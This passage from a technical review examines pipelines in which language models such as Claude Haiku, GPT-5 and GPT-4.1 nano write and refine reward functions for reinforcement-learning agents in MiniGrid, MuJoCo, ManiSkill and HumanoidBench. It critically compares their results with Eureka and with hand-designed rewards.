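1. Haiku reads a description of the task and its variables and writes a reward function. The function can keep notes during an episode, for instance that it has already paid the bonus for picking up the key. A program runs the code on dummy inputs and asks for a new version if it fails.
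2. An agent trains on the reward for 500 episodes, which is the probe run. If it succeeds at least 95% of the time, the reward goes straight to step 5.
3. Otherwise, a program checks the results against the rules in the table below and issues a warning for each one that applies.
4. Haiku receives its own code, the success rate, the mean reward, the warnings and a fixed list of common mistakes. It writes a new version, and the loop returns to step 2.
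5. After at most three revisions, a new agent trains from scratch for the full 3,000 episodes.

| Warning | When the program issues it |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking (collecting reward without completing the task) | Mean reward above 0.5 and success below 20% |
| Shaping too weak | Mean reward below 0.1 and success below 10% |
| Plateau | Success between 10% and 70%, and rising by less than 5 points, after more than 1,000 probe episodes |

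The plateau rule never applies in these experiments, because a probe run has only 500 episodes.

The rule for reward hacking can also give false alarms. The prompt recommends one-time bonuses of 0.1 to 0.3 for intermediate steps, and reaching the goal gives about 1. Suppose a reward function gives 0.2 for getting the key and 0.3 for opening the door. An agent that always opens the door but reaches the goal in only 10% of attempts receives about 0.6 on average. The program would warn of reward hacking, although the agent has already learned most of the task from this reward.

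The loop also lacks Eureka's safeguard of keeping the best reward, and trains the final agent on the latest one instead. If it uses all three revisions, the last one goes into full training without a probe run.

### Reward flooding and misread interfaces

One generated reward for DoorKey-8×8 gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps earned as much as reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding: small rewards at every step add up until they outweigh the reward for the task. The pacing in the corridor came from the same fault. Potential-based shaping would prevent it, but the pipeline doesn't require Haiku to use that form.

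The other common failure is misreading the interface. MiniGrid numbers its actions, with 0 for turning left and 2 for moving forward, but some rewards used these numbers as compass directions. Others used variables that didn't exist.

Wang and colleagues labelled 49 revised rewards according to these faults. They counted 23 cases of flooding, 17 misread interfaces and one reward that was too weak. The other eight had mixed faults or none. Misread interfaces were more common in the grid worlds and flooding in MuJoCo. A second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same label in 35 of the 49 cases. These proportions come from one small model working from a brief summary of the interface, so a fuller description might have prevented some of the misreadings.

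In a published example from DoorKey-8×8, Haiku's first reward gave 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, but also 0.01 for every step on which the agent held the key and the door was still closed. The agent could therefore earn as much by waiting 25 steps as by opening the door. The probe run with this reward reached 29% success. Haiku removed the per-step reward in its first revision, and the next two probe runs reached 67% and 78%. The final agent reached 99%, but it trained for six times as many episodes as a probe, so the last rise doesn't come from the reward alone.

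The final version's code records the furthest position the agent has reached but gives no reward for reaching it, although Wang and colleagues say this version tracks the agent's progress through the rooms to guide exploration. It differs from the first version in that it drops the reward for holding the key, raises the door bonus from 0.25 to 0.3, and penalizes standing still instead of running late.

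### Refined and hand-designed rewards

The table gives mean success rates. The two tasks it leaves out, BlockedUnlockPickup and MultiRoom-N6, stayed below 1% in every condition.

| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Hand-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
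| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% or 64.3% | 54.4% or 88.8% | 63.1% or 63.6% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| Reacher (MuJoCo) | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| FetchReach (MuJoCo) | 6.5% | 7.5% | 12.8% | 8.0% |

Refined rewards did about as well as hand-designed ones on most tasks and far better on KeyCorridor, where the agent needs a key to get into a room off a corridor. Wang and colleagues do not claim that generated rewards are better in general. They chose 12 main comparisons for significance tests, and nine were significant, but none of the 12 compares a refined reward with a hand-designed one.

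Refinement beat the hand-designed reward on KeyCorridor, but in repeat runs its lead was less than half the 57.5 points in the table. The table's 57.5-point gap is more than five times its standard error, so luck in those runs can hardly explain it. However, four other experiments used the same refinement procedure on this task as their reference case. It reached 71% and 40% with three seeds each, and 53% and 55% with up to five, for an average of about 55%.

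The hand-designed reward may also have been weak. MiniGrid supplies only a sparse reward, so KeyCorridor has no standard dense reward that specialists have revised for years, as Sony's designers revised GT Sophy's.

LavaGap, where the agent has to get past lava to reach the goal, is harder to interpret because the published figures conflict. One set puts refinement at 54.4%, below both the hand-designed reward and no shaping. The other, which the paper's discussion follows, puts it at 88.8%, well above both. Two repeats gave 82% and 93%, which fit the higher figure better. *Auto MC-Reward* (2024), a pipeline for Minecraft, also beat the sparse reward on LavaCrossing, another MiniGrid task with lava, which makes a gain on LavaGap plausible. Still, LavaGap shouldn't count as evidence for either side until the discrepancy is resolved.

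FourRooms is the only grid world where the agent scored highest without reward shaping. The agent only has to find a goal somewhere in four connected rooms, with no key or door to mark its progress. Wang and colleagues suspect that the shaping bonuses hindered exploration. The evidence that shaping lowered the score is stronger for the hand-designed reward than for the refined one. The hand-designed reward scored 9.5 points below no shaping, a gap almost six times its standard error, while the refined reward's 3.9-point gap could easily be due to chance.

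The curiosity bonus did badly on most of the grid worlds, at least partly because its weight was poorly tuned. On DoorKey-5×5, the success rate was 13% with the weight used in the main test and 100% with a tenth of that weight. On DoorKey-8×8, no tested weight raised the success rate above 1%. A hand-designed reward with tuned bonuses is a fairer baseline than a curiosity bonus with one fixed weight for all 13 tasks.

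### Episodes needed to learn

Wang and colleagues count how many episodes agents needed to reach 80% success. On both DoorKey tasks, agents with refined rewards needed fewer episodes than agents with hand-designed ones. Most of the other pipelines lack such a direct measure of learning speed. However, the count excludes the episodes used to refine the reward. Refinement can take up to three probe runs of 500 episodes each, which would add half as many episodes as the 3,000 used in final training.

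That is still a small search. If a refined reward reached the threshold 500 episodes sooner, three later training runs would make up for the 1,500 probe episodes.

Counting episodes probably understates how much interaction the probes use, though. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. An untrained agent usually runs out of time, so an episode from a probe run tends to contain more interactions than one from late in training. The search could therefore use a much larger share of the interactions than of the episodes.

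To check whether refinement only benefits from the extra episodes, Wang and colleagues trained agents without shaping and with one-shot rewards for 4,500 episodes.

| Condition | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping, 3,000 episodes | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| No shaping, 4,500 episodes | 4.7% | 12.9% |
| One-shot, 3,000 episodes | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| One-shot, 4,500 episodes | 57.9% | 54.8% |
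| Refined, up to 4,500 episodes in all | 97.6% | 86.7% |

On DoorKey-8×8, the extra training made almost no difference, so the gain must come from better rewards. The result on KeyCorridor is less clear, because the longer one-shot runs reached 54.8%, about the same as the average of the repeated refinement runs. If that average is more accurate than the headline figure, training longer on the first reward may work as well there as revising it.

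The experiment didn't include an extended run with the hand-designed reward, so it doesn't compare refined and hand-designed rewards at the same total budget. The hand-designed reward had already reached 100% on DoorKey-8×8, but it was at 29.2% on KeyCorridor, where another 1,500 episodes might have narrowed the gap considerably.

### HalfCheetah and Hopper

The two locomotion tasks come with dense rewards for forward speed and low effort, and Hopper also rewards staying upright. Even the condition without shaping therefore uses the benchmark's hand-designed reward. These tasks have no success rate, so Wang and colleagues report the return, the total reward per episode.

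| Reward | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own | 1,864 | 453 |
| Second hand-designed reward | 2,287 | 462 |
| One-shot | 2,190 | 485 |
| Refined, original rules | 2,040 | 525 |
| Refined, adapted rules | 2,215 | 472 |

Refinement with the original rules went wrong because every probe run met the condition for reward hacking. These tasks don't define success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero, while the mean reward was around 2,000. Haiku received a reward-hacking warning each time and removed parts of the reward that had been working.

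Wang and colleagues then adapted the rules to issue a warning if the return falls by more than 10% or changes by less than 5% between the first and second halves of the probe run. The false alarms stopped, but the results hardly changed. On HalfCheetah, refined rewards performed level with one-shot ones and slightly behind the second hand-designed reward. The standard deviations range from 405 to 749, and the adapted version had only six seeds, so the order of the rewards in this column means little.

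On Hopper, extra training mattered far more than the choice of reward. Refinement uses 1,600 episodes in total, with three probe runs of 200 and then 1,000 to train a new agent. Training one agent on the benchmark's own reward for all 1,600 episodes raised its return from 453 to 882, well above the 472 to 525 from refinement. Refinement discards the agent from each probe run, so its final agent trains for only 1,000 episodes.

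This is a failure of one set of rules, and other pipelines that revise rewards after a diagnosis may not share it. *MIRA* (Zhang, Xu and Sun, 2025) reports better final performance and sample efficiency on MuJoCo tasks than strong reward-design baselines. Its method trains a reward network alongside the policy and calls the language model only when measurements of the learning process look abnormal.

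### Which part of the feedback helps

The refined rewards did much better than one-shot rewards on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, but Haiku received another attempt, numbers from training, a list of common mistakes and warnings about its own reward all at once. Wang and colleagues removed these one after another.

| What Haiku received for the revision | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
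| Numbers and list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Numbers, list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Another attempt with only the numbers did not help on KeyCorridor, where one-shot rewards had reached 31.2%. Adding the list of mistakes raised the result by 59 points. The list is a few lines long and is the same for every reward. It includes an instruction to Haiku not to give bonuses at every step, an explanation of the action numbers, and a warning that a bonus of 0.1 may be too small.

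Only the warnings depend on the diagnosis, and the evidence that they help is weak. Neither of the last two gains is statistically clear. On DoorKey-8×8, one of the ten seeds reached only 1% success without warnings but 100% with them. The other nine averaged about 97% without warnings, nearly the same as the full method. Wang and colleagues see the one failed seed as a hint that warnings can rescue hard cases, but a single failure could equally be due to chance.

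If the list produces most of the improvement, Haiku could have been given it from the start. The one-shot prompt did not include it, so the main comparison between one-shot and refined rewards mixes the effect of better advice with the effect of revision. A later experiment separated these effects by giving both conditions the list and a full description of the interface. Only refinement also received the earlier code, the training numbers and the warnings. Wang and colleagues ran this experiment on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor with Haiku, Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

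None of the six contrasts was significant after correction for multiple tests. The correction is necessary because six independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result when there is no real effect. A moderate benefit from revision could still have gone unnoticed. Haiku's refined rewards on KeyCorridor had a standard deviation of 37.5 points, and with that much spread, two separate groups of ten runs would have to differ by about 35 points for the gap to be significant in a standard test. But the large benefit in the main table did not persist once both sides had the same advice.

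Simple searches also did well. One generated three rewards independently, tested each in a 500-episode probe run and trained the final agent on the best. Another, which worked like a small version of Eureka, generated two rewards, picked the better one after a probe run, generated two revisions of it using only the numerical results and kept the best of the four. Each search used 4,500 episodes, the same number as refinement.

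| Method | Prompt | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | Brief | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Best of three | Brief | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Refinement | Full description and list | 94.6% | 46.5% |
| Miniature Eureka | Full description and list | 98.4% | 61.7% |

No difference between methods with the same prompt is statistically clear. The miniature Eureka had the higher average on both tasks, even without any diagnosis. Choosing the best of several rewards seems to protect against a bad reward about as well as telling the language model what is wrong with that reward.

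### Results from rules that never applied

Several further experiments changed one part of the pipeline at a time, with three to five seeds each. They also happen to show how much results on KeyCorridor can vary by chance alone.

| Rule removed | KeyCorridor success, three seeds |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Reward hacking | 100% |
| Shaping too weak | 100% |
| Plateau | 18% |

The plateau rule could not apply in these runs, so removing it changed nothing in the pipeline, yet success fell by 53 points. Wang and colleagues recognize that this drop is not evidence about plateau warnings, but they take the rise from 71% to 100% as a sign that the reward-hacking rule gives false alarms. The threshold makes false alarms likely, as in the key-and-door example, but the 29-point rise is not evidence of them, because success can change by 53 points with no change to the pipeline.

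In another test, lowering the threshold of the inactive plateau rule coincided with a rise from 53% to 100%. The same caution applies to probe length. Success on KeyCorridor rose from 40% to 100% when the probe ran for 800 episodes instead of 500, and the researchers suggest longer probes for hard tasks. That may be good advice, but they tested three seeds per length, and the longer probes bring the search to as many as 2,400 episodes.

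To test the interface, Wang and colleagues removed the descriptions of events that the environment normally provides in words, such as the agent picking up a key, from both the prompt and the variables. They ran five seeds with and without these descriptions. Surprisingly, success on DoorKey-8×8 fell by only 2.2 points without them. Haiku could still use another variable, which names the object the agent is carrying, to detect that the agent had the key.

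On KeyCorridor, success rose from 55.2% to 86.8% when the descriptions were removed. After reading the generated code, Wang and colleagues suggest that the descriptions also reported events with irrelevant objects, and that Haiku wrote overly specific rewards around those events. The explanation makes sense, but chance produced larger differences on the same task. The result is therefore better evidence that the descriptions weren't needed than that they did harm. If they weren't needed, people would have less of the interface to write.

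### How much depends on the reward that the model happens to write

Results can vary because the language model writes a different reward each time, or because training is partly random even with the same reward. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues trained an agent on each of the 25 combinations of five one-shot rewards and five training seeds. If some rewards do much better than others across seeds, the reward matters. Large differences between seeds across rewards mean that some seeds tend to give better results. The remaining variation includes cases where a reward works with one seed but not with another.

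On DoorKey-8×8, differences between rewards account for 96% of the variation (95% interval 66% to 100%). In a related test, ten agents trained on one fixed reward had success rates with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. With ten different rewards and a fixed seed, the standard deviation was 47.5 points. Most rewards either worked or failed almost completely, and the training seed had little effect on which ones worked.

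The split is much less certain elsewhere. On KeyCorridor, the reward accounts for about half of the variation, but the interval runs from zero to 90%. On the two MuJoCo tasks in this test, more than half of the variation is in the remainder. This fits the weak results of refinement in locomotion, since a better reward can't remove variation that doesn't come from the reward.

The large differences between rewards also explain why picking the best of three works so well on DoorKey-8×8. One-shot rewards succeeded 58.3% of the time on average. If each reward either works or fails, the chance that all three fail is 0.417³, or about 7%. A search that always picks a working reward when there is one should therefore succeed about 93% of the time, close to the observed 92.3%.

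## Refinement without a given success metric

Most pipelines use a human-written success metric to choose between rewards, though the Gran Turismo pipeline had a vision-language model compare videos instead. Removing the need for such a metric would save human work on tasks where success is hard to define. It could also help where a metric exists but is too coarse to show how the agent succeeded.

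### Success without following the instruction

One task in HumanoidBench, a simulated benchmark for a two-legged robot with hands, is to deliver a box that is 80 cm wide but weighs only about 2.6 kg. The benchmark counts a delivery as successful if the box is within 10 cm of its target. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave a fuller instruction: walk to the box, stand behind it, keep in contact and push it to the target. With a reward from Eureka, the robot threw the box to the target, which met the success condition but ignored much of the instruction.

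Eureka is unlikely to correct this fault, because a thrown box counts as much as a pushed one. A person could add a rule against throwing, but would then have to anticipate kicking and every other shortcut.

### How the Reward Design Agent works

The Reward Design Agent (RDA) has a vision-language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, look at what each trained robot does:

1. GPT-5 receives the instruction, a picture of the scene and the environment's code, including the success condition. It divides the task into subtasks, seven for the box.
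2. It writes four candidate rewards for a ManiSkill task or eight for a HumanoidBench task. Each is a weighted sum of terms for the subtasks, plus a large bonus for success.
3. SAC trains an agent on each candidate. After the first round, training can continue from the best earlier agent.
4. RDA records three attempts by each agent. GPT-5 examines images from each attempt, along with the values of the reward terms, and scores every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 with a written explanation.
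5. The candidate with the highest average score wins. GPT-5 receives a summary of its recurring faults, rewrites at most one subtask and then revises the winning reward.

This continues for five rounds. RDA still uses the benchmark's success condition in its prompts and rewards, but it chooses between candidates based on GPT-5's scores.

In the published example, the robot leaned its torso against the box to push it. GPT-5 scored the subtask of placing both hands on the box at 0.5, because the images and the reward term for hand contact showed only weak contact. It rewrote the subtask to require continuous contact with both palms and changed the code to match. The first reward function multiplied the reward for pushing by the average contact of the two hands, while the new one used the lower of the two. If one hand's contact is 0.9 and the other's is 0.1, the multiplier falls from 0.5 to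 0.1. The new function also applied this multiplier to the reward for moving the box closer to the target.

On this task, the success rate reached 100% by the second round, so it could not have guided improvement after that. The score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the whole search.

GPT-5 seems to have missed another fault in the same example. The robot brought the box close to the target, then stayed pressed against it for almost 200 steps until time ran out. GPT-5 attributed this to imprecise placement, and the notes on the revision mention only hand contact. But in the published first reward, success gives a reward of 8 and ends the episode, while the other terms together can give up to 1.1 per step. With RDA's discount factor of 0.98, collecting 0.5 per step for the rest of the episode is worth about 24. The robot may therefore have stopped short because waiting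 earned more reward than finishing, as in the corridor.

### Success and adherence on 16 tasks

Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to rate adherence, or how closely the robot followed the instruction. They had it rate five videos of each trained agent four times each, on a scale from 1 to 5. With three seeds, this gave 60 ratings per task. The paper reports no human ratings.

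The table gives averages over 12 ManiSkill and 4 HumanoidBench tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Eureka used the same language model and computing budget as RDA.

| Reward | ManiSkill success | ManiSkill adherence | HumanoidBench success | HumanoidBench adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Benchmark's dense reward | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
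| Sparse reward | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

In the published text, the HumanoidBench values for the dense rewards are 0.08 for success and 0.25 for adherence, slightly higher than in the chart. The scale is also unclear. Lee and colleagues say they divided the ratings by 5, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible value, but two values in the table are lower.

RDA's small lead over Eureka in ManiSkill success comes from one task, plugging in a charger, which only RDA solved. If RDA always succeeded at that task and Eureka never did, Eureka averaged 0.95 on the other 11 tasks and RDA 0.89. Eureka succeeded more often on HumanoidBench. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that RDA has lower success rates on some tasks and say their main contribution concerns adherence.

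The adherence gap on HumanoidBench is large, but the adherence measure and RDA's method for choosing rewards both used a vision-language model to compare images of the robot with an instruction. Eureka's search used success rates and reward values, so the success column suits Eureka better.

A high adherence score also doesn't mean the robot completed the task. RDA reached full success on the box task with an adherence of 0.68. If the averages include that task, its agents averaged only 0.23 for success but 0.71 for adherence on the other three HumanoidBench tasks, so GPT-4.1 must have rated many failed attempts fairly highly.

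The dense rewards' low success rate on HumanoidBench is more damaging than their low adherence, because the benchmark's makers designed them to lead to success. Lee and colleagues wrote the instructions afterwards, so the low adherence is less surprising. But RDA trained 40 agents per task to find its reward, which took 240 to 360 GPU hours. Its later agents could also build on earlier training, so some of its lead over the dense rewards may come from training longer.

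Additional training doesn't explain most of the difference between RDA and Eureka. Lee and colleagues added RDA's components to Eureka one at a time on the charger and box tasks.

| Method | Success | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| With continued training | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| With visual analysis as well | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Full RDA, with subtasks | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Visual analysis made by far the largest difference to adherence, but a search was still needed. When RDA generated only one candidate per round instead of eight, success on these tasks fell from 1.00 to 0.20 and adherence from 0.84 to 0.46.

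### REvolve: ratings from human judgements

Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, use human judgements instead of a success metric. They argue that anyone who could write a good metric for a task could probably write a good reward just as easily. This is plausible for driving, where people recognize good behaviour more easily than they can define it, but less convincing for opening a cabinet door, where ManiSkill's success test is far simpler than its dense reward.

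In REvolve, GPT-4 Turbo writes a population of rewards and an agent trains on each. Evaluators then watch pairs of 30- to 40-second clips and choose the better one or declare a tie. They also tick boxes to show which aspects of the behaviour were good and which need work.

REvolve turns the choices into scores with the Elo system used in chess. The winner of each comparison gains points and the loser loses them, with a larger change if the result was unexpected. In a common version, an agent rated 1,500 gains 16 points for beating another agent rated 1,500 and about 24 for beating one rated 1,700.

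Higher-rated rewards are more likely to become parents of new ones. GPT-4 Turbo, prompted with the evaluators' comments, creates each new reward by changing one component of one parent or combining the best components of two. REvolve divides the population into several groups and occasionally moves rewards between them. A new reward joins its group if its rating is at least the group's average. This preserves some variety in the population.

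Hazra and colleagues tested REvolve on simulated driving, a running humanoid and a robot hand opening a door. They report that its agents outperformed those from Eureka and other baselines, with the same number of candidates per round as Eureka. The population search may not explain much of this advantage, because REvolve scored about the same as Eureka when Gao and colleagues later gave it automatic feedback in their tests of RF-Agent.

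REvolve's drawback is the amount of human attention it needs, because people must judge every new candidate. In Eureka's small study of human feedback, one person commented on one agent at a time. A batch of 16 agents makes 120 possible pairs, so one evaluator watching 35-second clips side by side would need 70 minutes to see every pair once. Elo ratings don't require comparing every pair, but fewer comparisons make the ratings less certain.

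### LEARN-Opt: a language model writes the metric

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a pipeline that uses neither a human judge nor a given success metric. LEARN-Opt receives a one-sentence objective and a written description of the system, which lists the actions and the variables the agent observes and explains how an episode starts and ends. It does not receive the environment's source code or an existing reward.

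A language model writes eight candidate rewards from this description. An agent trains on each, and the program records its states and actions in a table. The model then builds a test for the agents:

1. It reasons about what good behaviour would look like and proposes a way to measure it.
2. It writes code that calculates the measure from the recorded data.
3. It writes a second function that ranks the candidates by the result.

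LEARN-Opt repeats this process three times to get three separate tests, called analyzers. Each analyzer selects one candidate, and the winner is decided by majority vote. The model then revises the winning reward for five rounds, using its code and scores. The analyzers stay the same throughout the search, so the standard does not change.

People still supply a good deal of information through the descriptions, which Cardenoso and Caarls adapted from existing documentation and the simulator's source code. For the cabinet-opening task, the description states that the drawer counts as open when its position exceeds 0.35, the same threshold used in their evaluation metric. The model had to turn this condition into a test, but the definition of "open" was given.

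### LEARN-Opt compared with Eureka and hand-designed rewards

In the main experiment, Cardenoso and Caarls ran ten complete searches with each method on five tasks, using GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. They then trained new agents on each final reward with four seeds that the search had not used. They scored these agents with metrics they had written themselves, which Eureka had also used during its search but LEARN-Opt had not.

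| Task and measure | Hand-designed | Eureka, best of 10 | Eureka, average | LEARN-Opt, best of 10 | LEARN-Opt, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 | 5.02 | 3.40 | 5.59 |
| Quadcopter: distance to target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 7.82 | 5.55 | 8.07 | 5.30 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 5.90 | 3.99 | 5.42 | 4.46 |
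| Cabinet: share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

Each method's best reward beat the hand-designed one on four of the five tasks, but its average reward was worse on all five. Someone who runs a single search should therefore expect to do worse than with the simulator's existing reward.

Cardenoso and Caarls recommend running several searches, but a user without a success metric would then need another way to choose between the results, which is the problem LEARN-Opt is meant to solve. They used their own metrics to identify the best of their ten rewards. They also selected it on the same four seeds whose results they report, so those scores are probably somewhat too high.

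LEARN-Opt had the better average on two tasks and Eureka on three. This is a reasonable result for a method that has to write its own metric, but the comparison used a weak version of Eureka, with a much smaller language model than in the original experiments and half as many candidates per round. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute Eureka's poor result on the cabinet task to a gap between the objective and the source code it received. LEARN-Opt's written description stated the goal more clearly.

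Another experiment gave LEARN-Opt the human-written metrics and left the rest of the pipeline unchanged. The next table shows the average and standard deviation across ten searches.

| Task | LEARN-Opt's own metrics | Human-written metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (lower is better) | 5.59 ± 1.2 | 6.88 ± 3.4 |
| Quadcopter (lower is better) | 0.75 ± 0.49 | 0.46 ± 0.09 |
| Ant | 5.30 ± 2.50 | 7.01 ± 0.41 |
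| Humanoid | 4.46 ± 0.52 | 4.53 ± 0.33 |
| Cabinet | 0.15 ± 0.18 | 0.16 ± 0.22 |

On Ant, the human-written metric brought the average close to the hand-designed reward's 7.04 and reduced the standard deviation by about five-sixths. The Quadcopter results also improved and became more consistent. On these two tasks, much of the variation between searches apparently came from poor choices by the analyzers. The metric made little difference on Humanoid and the cabinet task and didn't help on Cartpole.

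The rewards also tended to work better with the seed used in the search than with new ones. LEARN-Opt's average on the cabinet task was 0.36 with that seed and 0.15 with new seeds. This drop matters more to someone who wants to reuse the reward than to someone who only wants one working policy and can keep the one already trained.

### The same misunderstanding in the reward and the test

A language model that writes both the reward and the test may make the same mistake in both. Suppose it takes "open the cabinet door" to mean that the gripper should reach the handle. The agent then receives reward for reaching the handle, and the test measures the distance between the gripper and the handle. An agent can get a perfect score without opening the door, and further refinement only makes it better at reaching the handle.

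Language models make mistakes that could cause this, such as the penalties that GPT-4 wrote backwards in Eureka and ORSO. A separate success metric limited the damage in those cases, but a test with the same error could have favoured the wrong agents.

LEARN-Opt's vote among three analyzers reduces errors when their mistakes are independent. If each analyzer independently chose wrongly 30% of the time, the majority would be wrong about 22% of the time. If all three made the same mistakes because they had misread the same description, the vote would still be wrong 30% of the time.

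Cardenoso and Caarls checked the analyzers' choices against their own metrics on 150 sets of results from Ant, Humanoid and the cabinet task. Agreement improved as they added analyzers, with no significant gain beyond three. This check is useful, but they also used it to choose three analyzers with one measure each, so human-written metrics influenced the design of the version meant to work without them. Their evaluation of the final rewards is a stronger check because it can reveal an error that all the analyzers share.

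RDA's main safeguard is that GPT-5 writes and revises the rewards while GPT-4.1 rates the finished agents. Lee and colleagues chose a different model to reduce bias, but both models come from the same company and may misread an instruction or a video in the same way. The Gran Turismo researchers compared their model's choices with people's, and a similar test would show how far to trust RDA's adherence scores. The benchmark's success condition independently checks whether the box arrived, but not how the robot moved it.

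REvolve avoids the problem more directly because people judge the agents and the language model only writes the rewards. The evaluators can still miss faults that don't appear in a short clip. A car that crashes once every ten minutes would look safe in most clips of 30 to 40 seconds.

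## What people still supply in each pipeline

LEARN-Opt was meant to work without a human-written metric, but its description of the cabinet task included the threshold for counting the drawer as open. The other pipelines also start from material people prepared, which the table lists for eight of them.

| Pipeline | Success metric | Named state variables | Task breakdown | Advice in the prompt | Training settings | Demonstrations or feedback |
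|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved templates (AutoRL) | Goal reached or distance travelled | Built into the template's terms | None beyond the terms | No prompt | Defaults, with network sizes searched in one study | None |
| DrS | Benchmark's success test | Used in the stage indicators | Ordered stage indicators | No prompt | SAC settings | 100 to 200 demonstrations per task family |
| Eureka | Code with chosen thresholds | Observation code | Hints in some task descriptions | Tips on scaling and exponentials | PPO, tuned for the hand-designed rewards | Optional comments or a human-written first reward |
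| Text2Reward | Judges finished agents only | Python classes with comments | Advice to use stages | Usual terms of a manipulation reward | PPO and SAC, tuned for the expert rewards | Optional example rewards and comments |
| ProgressCounts | Sparse reward, also used in training | Variable list and helper functions | Written by the language model | Helper functions serve as hints | Standard PPO, with a bonus weight per benchmark | None |
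| Gran Turismo | A goal sentence instead of a formula | Commented list of game variables | None | Fixed order: terms, code, weights | Chosen for GT Sophy | A person's comments after each round |
| 2026 grid-world study | Environment's success signal | Named fields and event descriptions | Visible in the events | List of common mistakes | One PPO setup per benchmark | Automatic warnings |
| Reward Design Agent | Benchmark's condition, in prompt and reward | Environment code | Steps in the instruction, refined by GPT-5 | One weighted term per subtask | SAC settings | GPT-5's scores |

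The easiest of these inputs to overlook come with the benchmark, so researchers don't have to write them for the experiment. Eureka's published materials show how much these benchmark inputs contain.

### Success conditions and ready-made variables

Every task in Eureka came with a success metric, and a person had to choose its thresholds, although Ma and colleagues describe the method as free of task-specific prompts and reward templates.

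| Task | Success condition |
|---|---|
| SwingCup | The cup is within 0.785 radians (45 degrees) of its target rotation |
| Kettle | The spout is within 0.05 of the bucket |
| PushBlock | Both distances are at most 0.1, with half credit if only the left one is |
| BlockStack | Both blocks are within 0.07 of their goals, and a third test checks the height |

Some of the metrics measure progress at every step. The Quadcopter metric is minus the distance to the target, and the metric for the four-legged Anymal is minus its error in following a set velocity. For Ant and Humanoid, the metric is the change in distance since the last step. Ma and colleagues call the baseline that trains on these metrics "Sparse", but on these four tasks it is a dense reward. People had therefore already supplied a usable training signal for these tasks, and GPT-4 had to improve on it.

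The observation code contains similar work. For Humanoid, it calculates the distance from the torso to a target, divides it by the length of a time step and stores the negative result under the name `potentials`, along with the previous value. Subtracting the previous value from the current one gives the robot's speed towards the target:

(previous distance − current distance) / time step

GPT-4 could write a dense reward for running with a single subtraction. If the robot gets 0.05 m closer to the target in 0.02 seconds, the subtraction gives its speed toward the target, 2.5 m/s. The code also computes the angle to the target and how upright the torso is.

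In manipulation tasks, the variable names indicate which points on an object matter. The cabinet task has a variable for where the gripper should hold the drawer. The Kettle task has separate positions for the kettle's handle, its spout and the bucket's handle. GPT-4 still had to combine these variables into a reward, but it didn't have to work out where to hold a kettle from its shape.

GPT-4 doesn't always need ready-made variables. In one published search on Humanoid, it ignored the stored distances and used the forward velocity directly. The MuJoCo version of the task has no target distance, and its observations are a single array of 376 numbers explained in a comment, so GPT-4 had to find each quantity by its position in the array. Eureka still beat the standard reward there. However, ready-made variables were easy to do without on this task, because forward velocity was both one of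 the listed quantities and the success metric. A manipulation task without grasp points would be a harder test.

Wang and colleagues supplied even more direct help on the two tasks in which a robot arm reaches for a target. The interface included the distance to the target and messages such as "moved closer", and the prompt recommended bonuses for reducing the distance. They limit their claims to tasks with reliable named variables and visible intermediate goals.

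Task descriptions can also tell the language model how to solve a task. The description for handing over an object says that the first hand has to throw it, and one of the door descriptions says that the hands need to catch the handle. GPT-4 received these descriptions word for word from the benchmark.

The task descriptions also contain apparent mistakes. Two door tasks are both described as closing an open door, but success means that a distance called `door_handle_dist` is above 0.5 in one and below 0.5 in the other. If the variable means the same thing in both, one of the descriptions must be wrong. Eureka can recover from this because it keeps the reward that scores best on the metric. A one-shot pipeline given the wrong description could train an agent to do the opposite of what the benchmark measures.

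### Eureka's prompt advice

Eureka's prompts are the same for every Isaac Gym and two-handed task, apart from the description and the code. They include several pieces of advice that an experienced reward designer might give a beginner:

- Keep the reward within a fixed range, for example by applying an exponential, and give each transformed component its own adjustable scale.
- If the success rate stays near zero, rewrite the whole reward.
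- If a component hardly changes during training, rescale it, rewrite it or remove it.
- If one component is much larger than the others, rescale it.

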